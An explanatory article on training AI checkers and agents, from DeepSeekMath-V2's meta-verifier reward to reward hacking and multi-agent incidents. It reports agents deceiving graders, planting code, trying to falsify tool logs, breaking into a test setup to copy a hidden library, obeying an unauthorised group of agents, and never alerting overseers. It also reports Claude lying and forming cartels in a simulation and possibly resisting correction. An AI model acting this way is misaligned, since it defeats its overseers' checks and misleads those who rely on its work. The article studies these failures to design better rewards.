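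Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model at the Chinese company DeepSeek to write and check mathematical proofs in ordinary language. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete proof got 1, a basically sound one with minor errors 0.5, and a fatally flawed one 0. The checker then learned to list a proof's faults and predict the score. If it predicted s′ and the mathematician gave s, its reward was

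1 − |s′ − s|

This formula doesn't measure whether the faults in the list are real. A checker could give a bad proof the correct score of 0, justify the score by citing a mistake that isn't in the proof, and still get the full reward. An agent that tried to repair the proof would then waste effort on the wrong step.

To close this loophole, Shao and colleagues asked mathematicians to grade the checker's criticisms and trained a second checker, the "meta-verifier", on those grades. The meta-verifier judges whether the faults reported by the first checker exist and justify its score. The researchers then multiplied the first checker's reward by the meta-verifier's mark, so inventing a fault could reduce the reward to zero. The average mark for the first checker's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. Because the meta-verifier also gave those marks,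 part of the rise could reflect criticisms that earned higher marks without being more accurate.

The proof writer also had to assess its own work. Without special training, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the separate checker easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore gave 76% of the reward for the proof and 24% for the self-assessment:

R = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × meta-verifier's mark

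Here s is the checker's score for the proof and s′ is the writer's own score. Both parts count only if the answer follows the required format. The next table shows the reward when the meta-verifier gives the self-assessment full marks.

| Proof | Writer's own verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 1.00 |
| Correct | Fatally flawed | 0.76 |
| Minor errors | Minor errors | 0.62 |
| Minor errors | Correct | 0.50 |
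| Fatally flawed | Fatally flawed | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Correct | 0.00 |

The writer always gets a higher reward for admitting a failure than for hiding it, and a higher reward again for a correct proof. It therefore does best if it finds and fixes its own errors before it finishes.

For the hardest problems, the finished model started with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then rewrote the best ones until a proof passed all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians marked the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American university competition in which the best human score was 90. When it did not fully solve a problem, it could usually identify the real faults in its proof.

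The same model wrote and checked these proofs, so the 64 checks were far from independent. The mathematicians' marks are much better evidence that the proofs were right. But they don't show how much the meta-verifier contributed, since the model also had other training and used a lot of computation.

### Learning to fool the checker

When a model is rewarded for satisfying a checker, training reinforces anything that works, including tricks. OpenAI lists persuading a grading model as a known form of reward hacking. In the July 2026 incident, agents tried to hide signs of cheating by printing text meant to mislead the grader and planting code where the grader ran. OpenAI says it also saw attempts to falsify records of tool use, but none changed the logs its graders and monitors received.

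Training can reward a trick before anybody notices it. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent could send inputs to the original and compare the outputs with those of its own version. It found a security flaw in this setup, broke in and copied the library. The high reward it earned made similar behaviour more likely.

The checker can learn bad habits too. If a designer rewards both the agent and the checker whenever the work is accepted, the checker does best by approving everything. Even a reward for accuracy can teach it to approve everything if most of the training examples are correct. Under the first DeepSeek formula, a checker that always answered "1" would get an average reward of 0.9 on a set with 90% correct proofs and 10% fatally flawed ones, without reading any of them.

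A less obvious risk of DeepSeek's method is that the checker can learn to repeat its own mistakes. In the last two rounds of training, people no longer labelled new proofs. Instead, the system ran the checker several times on each proof and used the meta-verifier to confirm any faults it reported. If no fault was confirmed, the system labelled the proof correct. A proof with an error that every run missed would therefore enter the training data as correct, and the next checker would earn full reward for missing the error again. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments, which suggests that such errors were uncommon, but the risk would grow if proofs became too hard for experts to check.

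### Did training teach agents to defer?

Training a sub-agent to do what the main agent asks may also teach it to obey other agents when it shouldn't. In the July incident, many agents dropped their own tasks to work for a group that had no authority over them. Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI believes sub-agent training played an important part in this deference.

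OpenAI's two published accounts make the narrower claim that this training probably led models to cooperate even where they had no collaboration tool. In its summary of the incident, OpenAI describes agents adopting one another's goals as a separate problem and doesn't trace it to any particular training.

Even for the narrower claim, the evidence is indirect. OpenAI had models search old training records for unauthorised communication. In one training run, the overall rate stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems also increased during training, so the rise in serious cases could be part of a wider tendency to break limits. OpenAI doesn't report training the same model with and without the collaboration tool, which would be a much better test.

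METR's investigation can't settle this because it didn't cover training or check OpenAI's claims. METR found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point accepted work that came directly or indirectly from a single coordinator. This confirms that many agents took orders from the group, but it doesn't show where they learned to do so. Anderson also points out that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. They may have followed the group because it offered an excuse for what they were already inclined to do.

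A commenter on the LessWrong post *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* suggests how sub-agents could learn to defer to other agents. Some published methods reward a sub-agent according to the main agent's result. If following the main agent's instructions usually leads to a good result, the sub-agent may learn to follow instructions from other agents, even when doing so lowers its own score. Kimi's method wouldn't teach this, because it doesn't train the sub-agents. The commenter says they don't know how OpenAI trains its models, so this is a guess.

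There is stronger evidence that training caused a different kind of behaviour. According to Anderson, Claude began to lie, form cartels and refuse refunds in a simulated business competition after Anthropic trained it on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents. When Anthropic left that training out for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. This suggests training an agent to resist others can also cause trouble. Anderson warns that such an agent may also hold on to its current goal too firmly when people try to correct it.

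### Choosing what to reward

A designer can reward the checker separately for reaching the right verdict, rather than for getting the work accepted. DeepSeek's first checker was trained this way, using mathematicians' scores. This removes the incentive to approve everything, if the training examples contain enough bad work. But it doesn't give the checker different blind spots from the agent it checks, especially if one model ends up in both roles, as DeepSeek's did. Anderson argues that adding another model to watch for bad behaviour won't solve the problem either, because training pushes models to hide the behaviour better as long as it still earns a high reward.

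Hidden tests make it harder for an agent to produce work that only appears to pass. But an agent may try to find the tests, as the one that stole the hidden library did, or guess wrongly about them, as the agents in the July incident did. Developers therefore need to keep hidden tests where the agent can't reach them, and still watch for attempts to find them.

Developers can plant errors to measure how often a checker passes bad work, and to give it the bad examples it needs in training. A small set of planted errors is weak evidence that a checker is reliable. A checker that catches all 60 planted errors could still pass about 5% of errors of that kind, since a checker with that rate would catch all 60 about one time in twenty (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05). It may pass a larger share of the agent's natural mistakes.

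To reduce deference, OpenAI is building training tasks that teach models to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them. These tasks will also need to include genuine instructions and useful warnings. Otherwise, a model could earn full reward by ignoring everyone, which would make it a poor sub-agent.

OpenAI also plans to reward models for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Such rewards might have helped in July. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), only a handful of the roughly 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

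Suppose that passing a task earns 1, failing earns 0, and reporting a fault in the task earns r. If a task is impossible and an agent estimates that it has a 20% chance of cheating successfully, its expected reward from cheating is 0.2, so reporting earns more only if r is above 0.2. If r is 0, any chance of cheating successfully makes cheating the better choice. But if r is 0.3 and the grader accepts every report, an agent with a 25% chance of solving a hard but fair task does better by reporting it as broken. The grader therefore has to confirm the fault before giving the reward, much as DeepSeek's meta-verifier confirms a criticism. Developers could make this easier by deliberately breaking some training tasks, so they know in advance which reports are true.
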